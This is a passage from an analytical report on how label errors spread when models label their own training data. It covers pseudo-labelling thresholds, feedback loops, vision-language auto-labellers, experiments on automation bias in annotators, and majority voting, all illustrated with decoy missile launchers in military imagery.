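In those experiments, the wrong labels were in the dataset before training began. A developer who already has a working model can also run it on new pictures and use its predictions as training labels. This is tempting with satellite and drone imagery because pictures arrive faster than people can label them. The model can then repeat a mistake it learned from its first labels in thousands of new ones.

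### Pseudo-labels, teachers and students

*Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes the simplest way for a model to label its own training data. A developer trains a model on a small labelled set. The model then predicts a class for each unlabelled picture and gives the prediction a probability. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the developer adds the picture to the training set with the predicted class as its pseudo-label. The developer then retrains the model on the enlarged set and may repeat the cycle.

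With only two classes, a threshold of 0.5 filters nothing, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves a smaller but cleaner set, as *SemiScope* (2026) explains for security data. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) points out that very strict thresholds may let through mostly easy pictures, which add little new information.

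Object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, are commonly trained using two copies of one model. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. One copy, the teacher, first learns from the labelled pictures. It then searches each unlabelled picture after a slight alteration, such as a mirror flip, and its boxes above the confidence threshold become pseudo-labels. The other copy, the student, gets the same picture with heavier alterations and is penalised where its boxes differ from the teacher's. The student also trains on the human labels, and a weight sets the balance between the two penalties. During training, the teacher's parameters gradually move towards the student's through a running average.

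*Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) notes that the teacher's boxes serve as ground truth for the student. Nobody has checked those boxes, and because the student in turn changes the teacher, a mistake can pass back and forth between the two copies without anyone seeing it.

### From 10,000 objects to 60,000

In the earlier example, analysts labelled 800 of 1,000 decoys as real, and the model learned to classify every decoy as real. Suppose the developer now runs that model on 50,000 new pictures, each showing one object, with 45,000 launchers and 5,000 decoys of the same make. The developer keeps every prediction.

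| Source of the labels | Decoys labelled "real" | Decoys labelled "decoy" | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Model | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Both together | 5,800 | 200 | 97% |

Across the whole dataset, the share of wrong labels rises only from 8 to 9.7 per cent, so a general quality check would barely register the change. But the errors are now much harder to repair. The share of decoys labelled "real" now exceeds Natarajan and colleagues' adjusted threshold of 0.9, so a developer who still relies on the analysts' confirmation rate will get every decoy wrong. Outvoting the wrong labels would take just over 5,600 pictures from a reliable source, up from just over 600.

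With random slips, the share of wrong labels falls instead, from 8 to 1.3 per cent. The model trained on that dataset classified everything correctly, so all 50,000 of its new labels are correct. Pseudo-labelling can dilute careless errors in this way, which is one reason it is popular.

### What a threshold of 0.95 stops

Suppose the developer keeps only predictions with a probability of at least 0.95. A well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the shares in its training labels, gives launchers a 1.0 probability of being real and these decoys 0.8. The threshold therefore excludes all 5,000 new decoys and admits all 45,000 launchers. The share of decoys mislabelled as real in the training data stays at 80 per cent, although the model still classifies every decoy as real.

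This protection depends entirely on the 200 decoys that the analysts recognised. Had they confirmed 960 of the 1,000 as launchers, the model would score every new decoy at 96 per cent, all of them would pass, and 5,960 of the 6,000 decoys would be mislabelled. A dataset without a decoy class gives a similar result however skilled the analysts are, because every decoy recorded in it is labelled "launcher". The threshold also fails when the sensor cannot tell decoys from launchers. A model trained on correct labels would score all such objects at 90 per cent, and the threshold would reject all 50,000 pictures. With the deceived analysts' labels, the score rises to 98 per cent and all 50,000 pass.

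Neural networks are also often overconfident. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, attribute this to training on hard labels, which give one class all the weight. If an overconfident model lets 3,000 of the 5,000 new decoys through, 3,800 of the 4,000 decoys in the dataset have the wrong label. That share is exactly 95 per cent, which meets the threshold, so even a perfectly calibrated model would pass the rest in the next round. If the first round is unfiltered, the share reaches 97 per cent, and a threshold added in the second round would no longer filter out the wrong labels.

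Recalibration may help less than it appears to. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (Klees, Heller and Rottmann, 2026) uses people's labels for a sample of detections to adjust the model's confidence scores to match the observed success rate. The adjustment depends only on the score, so if an overconfident model gives decoys and launchers the same score, both receive the same corrected value. In the example that value is 98 per cent, because the analysts labelled 9,800 of the 10,000 objects "real".

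### Confirmation bias in a network

Arazo and colleagues use the term confirmation bias for when a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels. Whitworth used the same term for analysts swayed by a false alarm. Arazo's team measured the effect on CIFAR-10, where people had labeled either 500 or 4,000 of the training pictures and the rest had pseudo-labels. The table gives the share of validation pictures that the network got wrong.

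| Training method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human-labelled pictures per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels in random proportions, which makes the network less confident. The minimum number of human-labeled pictures per batch matters because, with 500 human labels, a batch of 100 pictures would otherwise contain only about one. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty about its wrong predictions grew sharply during training, which makes confidence thresholds applied during training less reliable.

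Networks trained on the human labels alone had a test error of 43.6 per cent with 500 labels and 19.3 per cent with 4,000. The final method, which combined pseudo-labels with some further precautions, cut these figures to 8.8 and 6.0 per cent. Plain pseudo-labelling seems to have helped with 4,000 labels and hurt with 500, though the comparison is loose because the test pictures and training settings differed. The usual explanation is that a better first model makes fewer mistakes for later training to copy. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias is worse with fewer human labels, and that it depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are early in training.

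One of the remedies, putting a minimum number of human labels in every batch, assumes that those labels are right. In the example, four out of five human labels for decoys are wrong, so including more of them would reinforce the mistake. Arazo and colleagues also used classes of equal size and penalised networks that predicted some classes more than others. In a dataset that is 90 per cent launchers, the same penalty would push the network to label real launchers as something else.

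### Objects outside the known classes

A new type of decoy may appear only after analysts have finished labelling. The closest published experiments are on open-set detection, in which the unlabelled images contain types of object that are missing from the labelled ones.

Liu and colleagues divided the 80 object classes of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, into known and unknown. They used 4,000 labelled pictures that showed only known objects and left the other pictures unlabelled. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Missed objects and false alarms both lower the score.

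| Known / unknown classes | Human labels only | With pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels and an outlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 60 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| 40 / 40 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| 60 / 20 | 16.6 | 23.1 | 24.9 |

Pseudo-labelling helped in every row, but it helped least when most classes were unknown. Detectors often labelled unknown objects as a known class with high confidence, so the wrong labels passed the threshold. The student model learned from them, the teacher model was updated from the student, and the share of unknown objects labelled as a known class rose during training. Liu and colleagues call this semantic expansion, because the known class grows to cover objects that don't belong to it. *Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Uncurated Unlabeled Data for Remote Sensing Images* (2023) describes the same problem in overhead images, where a threshold on the box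 score also failed to keep unknown objects out.

The outlier filter is a separate network, trained to distinguish crops of known objects from patches of background. Given one known and one unknown object, it ranked the known one higher 91 per cent of the time. Ranking by the detector's own confidence was right only 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The filter would probably do worse on decoys than on COCO's unknown objects, because decoys are designed to resemble a known class and patches of empty ground contain no information about what a fake launcher looks like.

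With the filter, a detector trained on COCO's labels and 1.7 million unlabelled pictures from another collection scored 43.1, compared with 40.9 for one trained on COCO's labels alone. A detector trained on human labels for both collections scored slightly lower, at 42.9, and Liu and colleagues suspect that errors in the human labels explain the difference.

More recent work examines whether unknown objects do more harm when they resemble the known classes. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, trained classifiers on 40 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and 50,000 unlabelled ones, then added up to 50,000 pictures from other sources. Adding pictures from CIFAR-100, whose animals and objects resemble CIFAR-10's, cut the accuracy of two training methods, FlexMatch from 79.2 to 64.3 per cent and FixMatch from 71.3 to 62.5 per cent. Photographs of textures did no measurable harm, although that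 collection is small and could make up only a tenth of the mixture. Decoys are made to resemble a known class as closely as possible, so they belong at the harmful end of this range.

At the end of FlexMatch's training, CIFAR-100 pictures passed the threshold only about 3 per cent as often as CIFAR-10 pictures did. Either this low rate is enough to do serious harm, or most of the damage happened earlier in training.

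Chen and colleagues also warn that test accuracy can hide the problem, an effect they call accuracy masking. When they added photographs of house numbers to the unlabelled data, FixMatch lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, well within the variation between runs. Yet its predictions on unlabelled pictures had bunched into a few classes, and their index of this bunching had nearly quadrupled. Accuracy did reveal the damage to FlexMatch, which lost almost 10 points from the same house numbers. As in the earlier experiments, the test pictures came only from the ten known classes, so labelling every house number "ship" would not in itself have lowered a classifier's score.

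### Feedback over many rounds

Developers who repeatedly retrain a model usually add some new human labels each time. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, showed when this limits the model's bias, meaning the difference between how often the model predicts a label and how often people gave it. In each round, people label m new pictures, the current model labels k, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far. If each new model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ, then the bias after any number of rounds is at most δ × (m + k)/m.

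Suppose the dataset's bias has settled at B. In each new batch, the model labels a share k/(m + k) with bias B + δ, and people label the rest with no bias. The dataset's bias stays at B only if B = (B + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives B = δk/m. The model's bias is δ higher, so its limit is δ(m + k)/m. That limit is 2δ if people label half the new pictures and 5δ if they label a fifth. If people stop labelling, there is no limit.

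Taori and Hashimoto tested this on CIFAR-like pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80 per cent of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Overall accuracy also improved, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

They also used imSitu, a set of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In the activities they studied, people had labelled about 70 per cent of the subjects female. The first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time, so δ was already 20 points and the limit was above 100 per cent, too high to constrain the result. Within 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" for 97 per cent of these pictures when models supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and for 95 per cent when they supplied half.

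In the decoy example the gap is also 20 points, because analysts label 80 per cent of the decoys real and the model labels them all real. If analysts keep labelling half of the new pictures and the model labels the rest, the share of wrong labels on decoys will settle near 90 per cent. If analysts label only a fifth, it will settle near 96 per cent, enough to pass a threshold of 0.95. The theorem measures bias against the human labels rather than the truth, so fresh labels from the same analysts only pull the dataset back towards 80 per cent. The proof also assumes that the mix of objects in the pictures never changes, but an opponent whose decoys are working has good reason to put out more.

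The dog experiment was stable because the model's predictions came out in roughly the same proportions as its training labels. A developer can enforce this match by using soft labels, which record a probability for each class. If each of the 5,000 new decoys enters the dataset as 80 per cent "real" and 20 per cent "decoy", the combined share labelled "real" stays at 80 per cent, and the correction of Natarajan and colleagues still works.

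### Labels from general-purpose vision models

Developers no longer need a first model of their own. Vision-language models, which learn to connect images with words from large collections of captioned pictures, can look for any object a user names. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used three such models to label four public datasets and trained 445 detectors on subsets of the results. The whole team works for Voxel51, a company that makes data tools. They put the computing cost of labelling all four datasets at $1.18, compared with about $124,000 for a commercial annotation service.

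On everyday photographs, the detectors scored nearly as well as those trained on human labels, with 0.77 against 0.82 on one dataset and 0.54 against 0.59 on COCO. On pictures taken from moving cars, the best detector scored 0.30, against 0.43 with human labels. Griffin and colleagues think the gap is wider there because the vision-language models had seen few pictures from that viewpoint. Military vehicles photographed from above are probably at least as unfamiliar to these models.

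Griffin and colleagues compared confidence thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest produced the best detector in 9 of 11 comparisons, and the highest produced the worst in all 11. On the VOC photographs, with the most reliable of the three models, only about 60 per cent of the labels at 0.2 matched a human label. At 0.8, 94 per cent did, but nearly half of the objects had no label. Griffin and colleagues therefore advise against high thresholds. This is good advice for scattered mistakes, and it agrees with the finding of Rolnick and colleagues that networks tolerate a great deal of random noise. However, a developer who follows it with data affected by deception gives up the one setting that would have excluded the 5,000 decoys.

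The list of class names matters as much as the threshold. The pipeline in *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026) uses one model to outline everything in a scene, a language model to list the objects present, and a third model, CLIP, to match each outline to a name from a fixed list. If that list includes "missile launcher" but has no name for decoys, CLIP will label a convincing decoy "missile launcher".

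Automatic labellers also tend to mark too much. In the most crowded scene of *IndoorCrowd* (2026), a set of indoor footage, the labelling model SAM3 drew 3,596 outlines for 2,128 people, and only 52 per cent were correct. *IndoorCrowd* still recommends SAM3 as a starting point, because it missed few people and a reviewer can easily delete the false outlines. A reviewer would be less likely to delete a false outline around a decoy, because the decoy would look like a launcher to them too.

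In the method of Klees and colleagues, a vision-language model finds the objects, people label a few, and each remaining object gets a soft label, an average of the human labels on similar-looking objects. On COCO, a detector trained this way scored 40.5, compared with 40.9 for full human labelling, at 1 per cent of the labelling cost. If the only human label on an object resembling a group of decoys is wrong, the whole group gets the wrong label, though a correct label would spread just as widely. The method also estimates how much human labelling supports each soft label, so a developer could discover that thousands of "launchers" depend on one person's judgement.

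Few of these methods have a public test on military pictures. Labelled aerial data are scarce, so *OS-W2S* (2025) uses an automatic engine to label aerial scenes for a large benchmark. If such an engine misnames an object type, the benchmark will score detectors as correct when they repeat the error. Public military datasets are scarcer still, so *AutoDetect* (2025), which develops a method for detecting deliberately poisoned training data, had to assemble its own collection of 1,456 images in three classes.

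*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on a newly collected military dataset. It merged cars, buses, lorries and tanks into a single "vehicle" class so that detectors trained on civilian pictures could be compared, which means the test doesn't count mistaking a bus for a tank as an error.

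## Experiments with annotators who see a model's suggestion

Few developers would train on a model's labels without checking them. The usual check is model-assisted annotation, in which a person reviews the model's labels, as analysts do with Maven's boxes. In the earlier example, an alert reviewer could catch the 5,000 decoys that the model calls launchers among the 50,000 new pictures. But the word "launcher" is already on the screen when the reviewer first sees the picture. Researchers have measured how such suggestions affect people's answers, though mostly with volunteers and in tasks very different from military imagery analysis.

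### Where suggestions help

Even suggestions that are only half correct can improve the labels. In *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (Greinacher and Horn, 2018), 66 people with no annotation experience marked the names of people and organisations in 14 German news articles, and saw suggestions for half of the text. Suggestions that were only 10 per cent correct brought no significant gain. With suggestions that were 50 per cent correct, the share of correct annotations rose from 83.9 to 87.6 per cent, missed names fell by 36 per cent, and each correct annotation took 6.5 seconds instead of 8.2. Suggestions that were 90 per cent correct also helped, and made the work feel lighter.

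Greinacher and Horn simulated the suggestions using the mix of errors made by a real name-recognition program. Nearly nine in ten of those errors were missed names or names with the wrong boundaries, which a person can notice by reading the text. About one in ten was a name given the wrong type or something else marked as a name. A decoy labelled "launcher" is an error of this rarer sort, so the gain may not carry over to decoys.

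Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, found a larger gain. They had 21 social science students sort German tweets by whether each tweet supported the government's pandemic measures, rejected them, commented on them neutrally or had nothing to do with them. The team trained a model on 200 tweets that experts had labelled, then scored the students on 60 of those tweets, mixed in among new ones.

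| Suggestions the students saw | Accuracy on the 60 control tweets |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| From the model trained on experts' labels | 91% |
| From the same model, retrained in the second round on each student's own labels | 83% |

The students accepted about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and this share did not grow from the first round to the second. They made sensible corrections, for example when the model labelled a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on public policy. Beck, Lee and colleagues concluded that the students stayed critical of the suggestions.

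This may be right, but the accuracy scores can't show it. The control tweets came from the data used to build the model, so its suggestions for them matched the experts' labels at least 94 per cent of the time, and the students improved by following those suggestions. The model was right only 68 per cent of the time on tweets held back from training. But the new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody could count how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. The team also removed one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. That is normal practice, but this student was the clearest case of automation bias.

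The students whose model was retrained on their own labels were in a small feedback loop. Beck, Lee and colleagues found no general amplification of errors, though individuals differed widely. One student accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, while another, whose model changed less, accepted the most. Retraining does not explain most of the gap between 91 and 83 per cent, because the two groups already scored 90 and 84 per cent in the first round, when both saw suggestions from the original model. The retraining covered only 70 tweets per student, which gave a loop little time to show its effects.

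### Wrong suggestions that look right

For decoys, the important measurement is how often people accept a wrong suggestion that seems plausible. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, measured this with 18 clinicians, 14 of them third- or fourth-year medical students. The clinicians marked medical terms in doctors' notes and matched each to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second stage, a program filled in many of the labels beforehand, 85 per cent of them correctly. The clinicians accepted more than 99 per cent of the correct suggestions.

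The median user also accepted 17 per cent of the wrong labels unchanged, though one user accepted only 8 per cent and another 58 per cent. The user who accepted 58 per cent had scored above average in the first stage, and the one who accepted 8 per cent had scored below average, so the most accurate annotators are not necessarily the best at checking suggestions. Small flags that marked each suggestion as high or low confidence made no noticeable difference.

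The accepted errors clustered on a few items. For a patient with a persistent cough, the program proposed "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten of the about 14 users who saw suggestions accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a heart problem called apical ballooning. The screen showed each concept's category, and users could open its definition with one click. The wrong labels resembled the words on the page, and the users did not look further. Analysts can make the same mistake with a decoy, but the evidence against it is seldom as easy to reach.

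Levy and colleagues also showed five users suggestions that marked non-medical text as medical terms. These users kept a third of those marks on average. Nobody in the other groups marked any of the examples the paper gives, such as the word "sister", so those errors would not have happened without the suggestions.

Suggestions also reduced the number of terms that users found themselves. Among the harder terms, for which the program offered no suggestions, users with suggestions marked a median of 58 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for users without them. Yet all of the users with suggestions said that the pre-filled labels had made it easier to spot what was missing. The same effect in military annotation would make annotators less likely to add a real launcher that the model had overlooked.

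*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared types of error in a larger experiment. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" ("Scopes" are categories of greenhouse gas emissions). The workers judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors.

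| Type of wrong suggestion | Share that workers caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Figure that the task's rules exclude | 31% |

Workers could find the first two types by comparing the suggestion with the table. To find the third, they had to understand the rules, which excluded, for example, figures that covered only part of a company. Similarly, a reviewer who compares a decoy with a reference picture of a launcher finds no mismatch. Lack of knowledge also led workers to reject correct suggestions. In one BlackBerry table, the suggested figure was right for a reason that few of them knew, and only 21 per cent accepted it.

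The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot separate workers who followed the suggestion from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

### Effort, pay and coloured boxes

*Bias in the Loop* also tested three ways of influencing the workers. In one, half of them had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions than the others. They let more errors through but also overturned fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' age, sex and other characteristics. The requirement could matter more for decoys. A reviewer who rejects "launcher" has to say what the object is instead, and if the menu has no entry for a decoy, accepting the suggestion is much easier.

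Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong had no clear effect on how workers treated the next seven. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers did not help either, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. A worker's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier in a separate survey, predicted performance best. Workers who liked AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate. Only 1,230 of the workers had taken the survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may share some other trait that makes them careful.

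Ten tables are also too few to show how people behave after months of working with a model that is nearly always right. An earlier review of automation bias, cited in a later experiment on aircraft recognition, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A model that labels thousands of lorries correctly may make its reviewers less alert when a decoy appears.

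Colour can direct reviewers' attention. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues asked 120 online participants to each correct the boxes that a detector had drawn around objects in 15 images of street scenes. Half of the participants saw box borders coloured from blue, where the detector was sure of a box's position, to red, where it was unsure. The researchers scored each box by how much it overlapped a carefully drawn reference box.

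| Source of the boxes | Average overlap with the reference |
|---|---|
| The dataset's original labels | 84.7% |
| The detector | 86.9% |
| Participants, plain boxes | 88.28% |
| Participants, coloured boxes | 88.98% |

Participants with coloured boxes also worked 7.2 per cent faster. The gain in quality was small, and after the researchers accounted for the quality of the detector's first boxes, it remained only on the harder images. The detector was trained on labels from the same dataset, but its boxes were better than the dataset's own, as one would expect if most errors in the labels were scattered.

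The colours' effect on which boxes people edited is more relevant here. Participants without colours edited the detector's surest boxes more often than its doubtful ones. Participants with colours did the reverse, and they edited the surest boxes, which had blue borders, less often than participants without colours did. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that reviewers may treat a blue border as an endorsement, which would be automation bias if the detector's confidence were misplaced.

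The study fixed the class of every object in advance, so it tested only the position of the boxes. Colouring the class labels in a similar way could help or hinder analysts in spotting decoys, depending on the labels that trained the model. As with a confidence threshold, the colours would expose decoys only if the analysts who labelled the training data had recognised enough of them to make the model unsure. If those analysts had confirmed nearly all of them as real launchers, the decoys would look almost as blue as real launchers and get less attention than they would without colours.

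### Friend or foe in nine countries

Two related experiments used a military task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft in a drawing belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After answering, most saw advice from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

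People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. They did so more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. The chance of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

The 23 per cent includes changes from wrong answers to right ones. It is also a share of all rounds, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change. With two possible answers and advice that was right half of the time, the advice contradicted people in about half of the rounds. If almost nobody changed an answer that the advice supported, people gave way in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. This is less gullible than it sounds, because in practice rounds, without time pressure,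 participants got an average of 2.65 answers out of five right. That is hardly better than guessing, and a person who is guessing does no worse by taking advice that is right half of the time.

A later experiment casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who would do this job. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The summary tables show that the cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent. The comparison of the conditions gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but a similar ratio. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively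 tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they needed advice less. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time.

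To isolate automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Members of the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials. That total is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which the advice was correct. Wrong advice would have had a right answer to overturn in about a quarter of the trials, and participants would have given way in about a third of those.

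Too much scepticism also does harm. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification.

### A model of the loop

These experiments mostly cover one sitting. Simple arithmetic shows what the same habits would do if developers retrained a model on reviewed labels again and again. Suppose that in each round analysts label a new batch of decoys, all of the same make, and that the model proposes for every one of them whichever label was more common in the previous batch. With probability a, an analyst adopts the proposal. (In the earlier formulas, a was the rate at which analysts rejected real launchers.) Otherwise she judges the picture as if there were no model and labels the decoy "real" with probability h, the confirmation rate. If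 the model is wrong about the decoys, the share labelled "real" is

a + (1 − a)h.

If the model is right, the share is (1 − a)h. In the first round there is no model, so the share is h.

If h = 0.8, 80 per cent of the labels in the first batch are wrong, and the model learns to label the decoys as launchers. If a = 0.3, the share of wrong labels in the second batch after review is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86 per cent, which is higher than the 80 per cent the analysts would have got wrong without a model.

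Suppose the analysts receive a briefing on this make of decoy, and h falls to 0.4. Working alone, they would now label 60 per cent of the decoys correctly, enough for a model trained on their labels to learn the correct label. But they are reviewing the old model's proposals, so 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of the labels are still wrong. The retrained model repeats the mistake, and 58 per cent of the labels in the next batch are wrong too. The cycle ends only if the share of wrong labels drops below half, which requires h to be below (0.5 − a)/(1 − a), or about 29 per cent.

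If h had been 0.4 from the beginning, the first model would have been right, and reviewing its proposals would have reduced the errors from 40 to 28 per cent. The same analysts labelling the same pictures would therefore get 28 or 58 per cent of the labels wrong, depending on what the model had learned first.

| Adoption probability a | A wrong model corrects itself if h is below | A right model goes wrong if h is above |
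|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 or more | never | never |

Between the two thresholds, the model keeps whichever answer it started with. The change at the lower threshold is abrupt. With a = 0.3 and h = 0.30, the labels stay 51 per cent wrong indefinitely. With h = 0.28, one batch is 49.6 per cent wrong, the model switches to the other answer, and the next batch is 19.6 per cent wrong. A commander who paid for better training might see almost no improvement for years, then a sudden large one.

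Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias does not apply here because it assumes a steady supply of human labels that the model has not influenced. After the first round, the model influences every human label.

### How well the experiments fit the model

The formula for a wrong model can also be written h + a(1 − h), where a applies only to analysts who would have rejected the wrong label on their own. The best estimates of a therefore come from people whose own judgement is known. The aircraft experiments come close to meeting this condition, because participants answered before they saw the advice. The marks on ordinary words in the clinical study are also useful, because no one in the published examples made the error without the suggestion. The ranges for the aircraft task are the two sets of rates that Kahn and colleagues report, doubled because about half of the advice disagreed with the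 participant.

| Group | Rough value of a | A wrong model corrects itself if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, wrong labels | at most 17% | 40% |
| Clinicians, marks on text that was not a medical term | 33% | 25% |
| West Point cadets | 13–28% | 43–31% |
| Young adults | 23–46% | 35–7% |

The value of 0.3 is therefore plausible as an average over many items, but the loop runs separately for each make of decoy. If people adopted 70 per cent of the suggestions on a fifth of the items and 4 per cent on the rest, the average would be 17 per cent. Retraining would probably remove most of the errors on the low-adoption items and preserve those on the high-adoption items. The label "persistence", which ten of about 14 users accepted, would be in the high-adoption group. Decoys probably would be too, since their makers want "launcher" to seem the obvious answer.

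The model also uses the same value of a for right and wrong suggestions, although the clinicians adopted correct suggestions much more readily. This makes the loop safer for ordinary errors than the arithmetic implies, because reviewers can often see that a suggestion fits. With decoys, however, the wrong suggestion seems to fit the picture. Reviewers might even resist a correct suggestion of "decoy", as the online workers resisted the correct BlackBerry figure. If they adopted such suggestions only 10 per cent of the time and labelled 60 per cent of the remaining decoys as real, 54 per cent of the labels would be wrong, and training on them would make a correct model wrong.

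The share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept does not show whether they adopted the suggestions or would have made the same mistakes alone. In *Bias in the Loop*, workers accepted 69 per cent of the suggestions that broke the task's rules. The formula gives 69 per cent if nobody simply adopted the suggestion and 69 per cent would have made the mistake alone (a = 0, h = 0.69), if a = 0.3 and h = 0.56, or if 69 per cent adopted the suggestion and nobody would have erred alone (a = 0.69, h = 0). Better training would help in the first case, and hiding the suggestion would help in the last.

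Another simplification is that the model learns only from the latest batch. Real datasets usually keep their old labels, which doesn't change the thresholds but slows the escape. Suppose the dataset already holds three batches of 1,000 decoys, with 80, 86 and 86 per cent labelled "real", and excellent training of the analysts then cuts h to 0.2. Each new batch is 44 per cent wrong, so it adds 120 more correct labels than wrong ones. The old batches contain 2,040 more wrong labels than correct ones, so it would take 17 new batches to cancel the difference. Even with analysts who never erred on their own, it would take six. If the developer could find and remove the old labels, one batch would be enough.

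The arithmetic also assumes that rejected suggestions affect training, which is uncertain if the dataset has no decoy class. If the reviewer deletes only the box and keeps the picture in the training set, the deletion counts as evidence against "launcher", because detectors normally treat everything outside the boxes as background. If the reviewer throws the whole picture away, the model will keep mistaking decoys for launchers, even if analysts confirm few of them as launchers.

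None of the seven experiments used images that an opponent had arranged to deceive, and none tested trained imagery analysts. The professionals most like them are probably the radiologists in a study that Levy and colleagues cite, in which a decision aid helped the weaker readers and hindered the best ones. If analysts respond similarly, the people most likely to recognise a decoy would lose the most from seeing the model's label. An army could test this on its own training ranges, where it knows which vehicles are real. It could show some analysts the pictures alone and others the same pictures with a wrong label. The first group would give h for those decoys, and the difference between the groups would give a.

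## Finding and correcting deceived labels

Most methods for cleaning a dataset look for disagreement between annotators, between a model and a label, or between an image and similar ones. Decoys are hard to detect this way because analysts working independently will mistake the same decoy for a real target, and a model trained on their labels will repeat the mistake.

### More annotators

Developers often ask several people to label each picture and then take the majority answer. If each of three annotators is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent of cases. If each annotator labels a decoy as real 80 per cent of the time, the same formula shows that the majority is wrong about decoys in 89.6 per cent of cases.

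| Annotators | Majority wrong, each errs 20% of the time | Majority wrong, each errs 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

A developer who pays analysts to vote on decoys therefore gets worse labels. Recording each label's share of the votes, instead of only the winning label, at least shows that a fifth of the analysts disagreed.

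In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that uses those objections. It starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, such as how often she calls a decoy real. It then recalculates the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed, so one analyst's mistake on a decoy doesn't change the probability that the next analyst will make it too.

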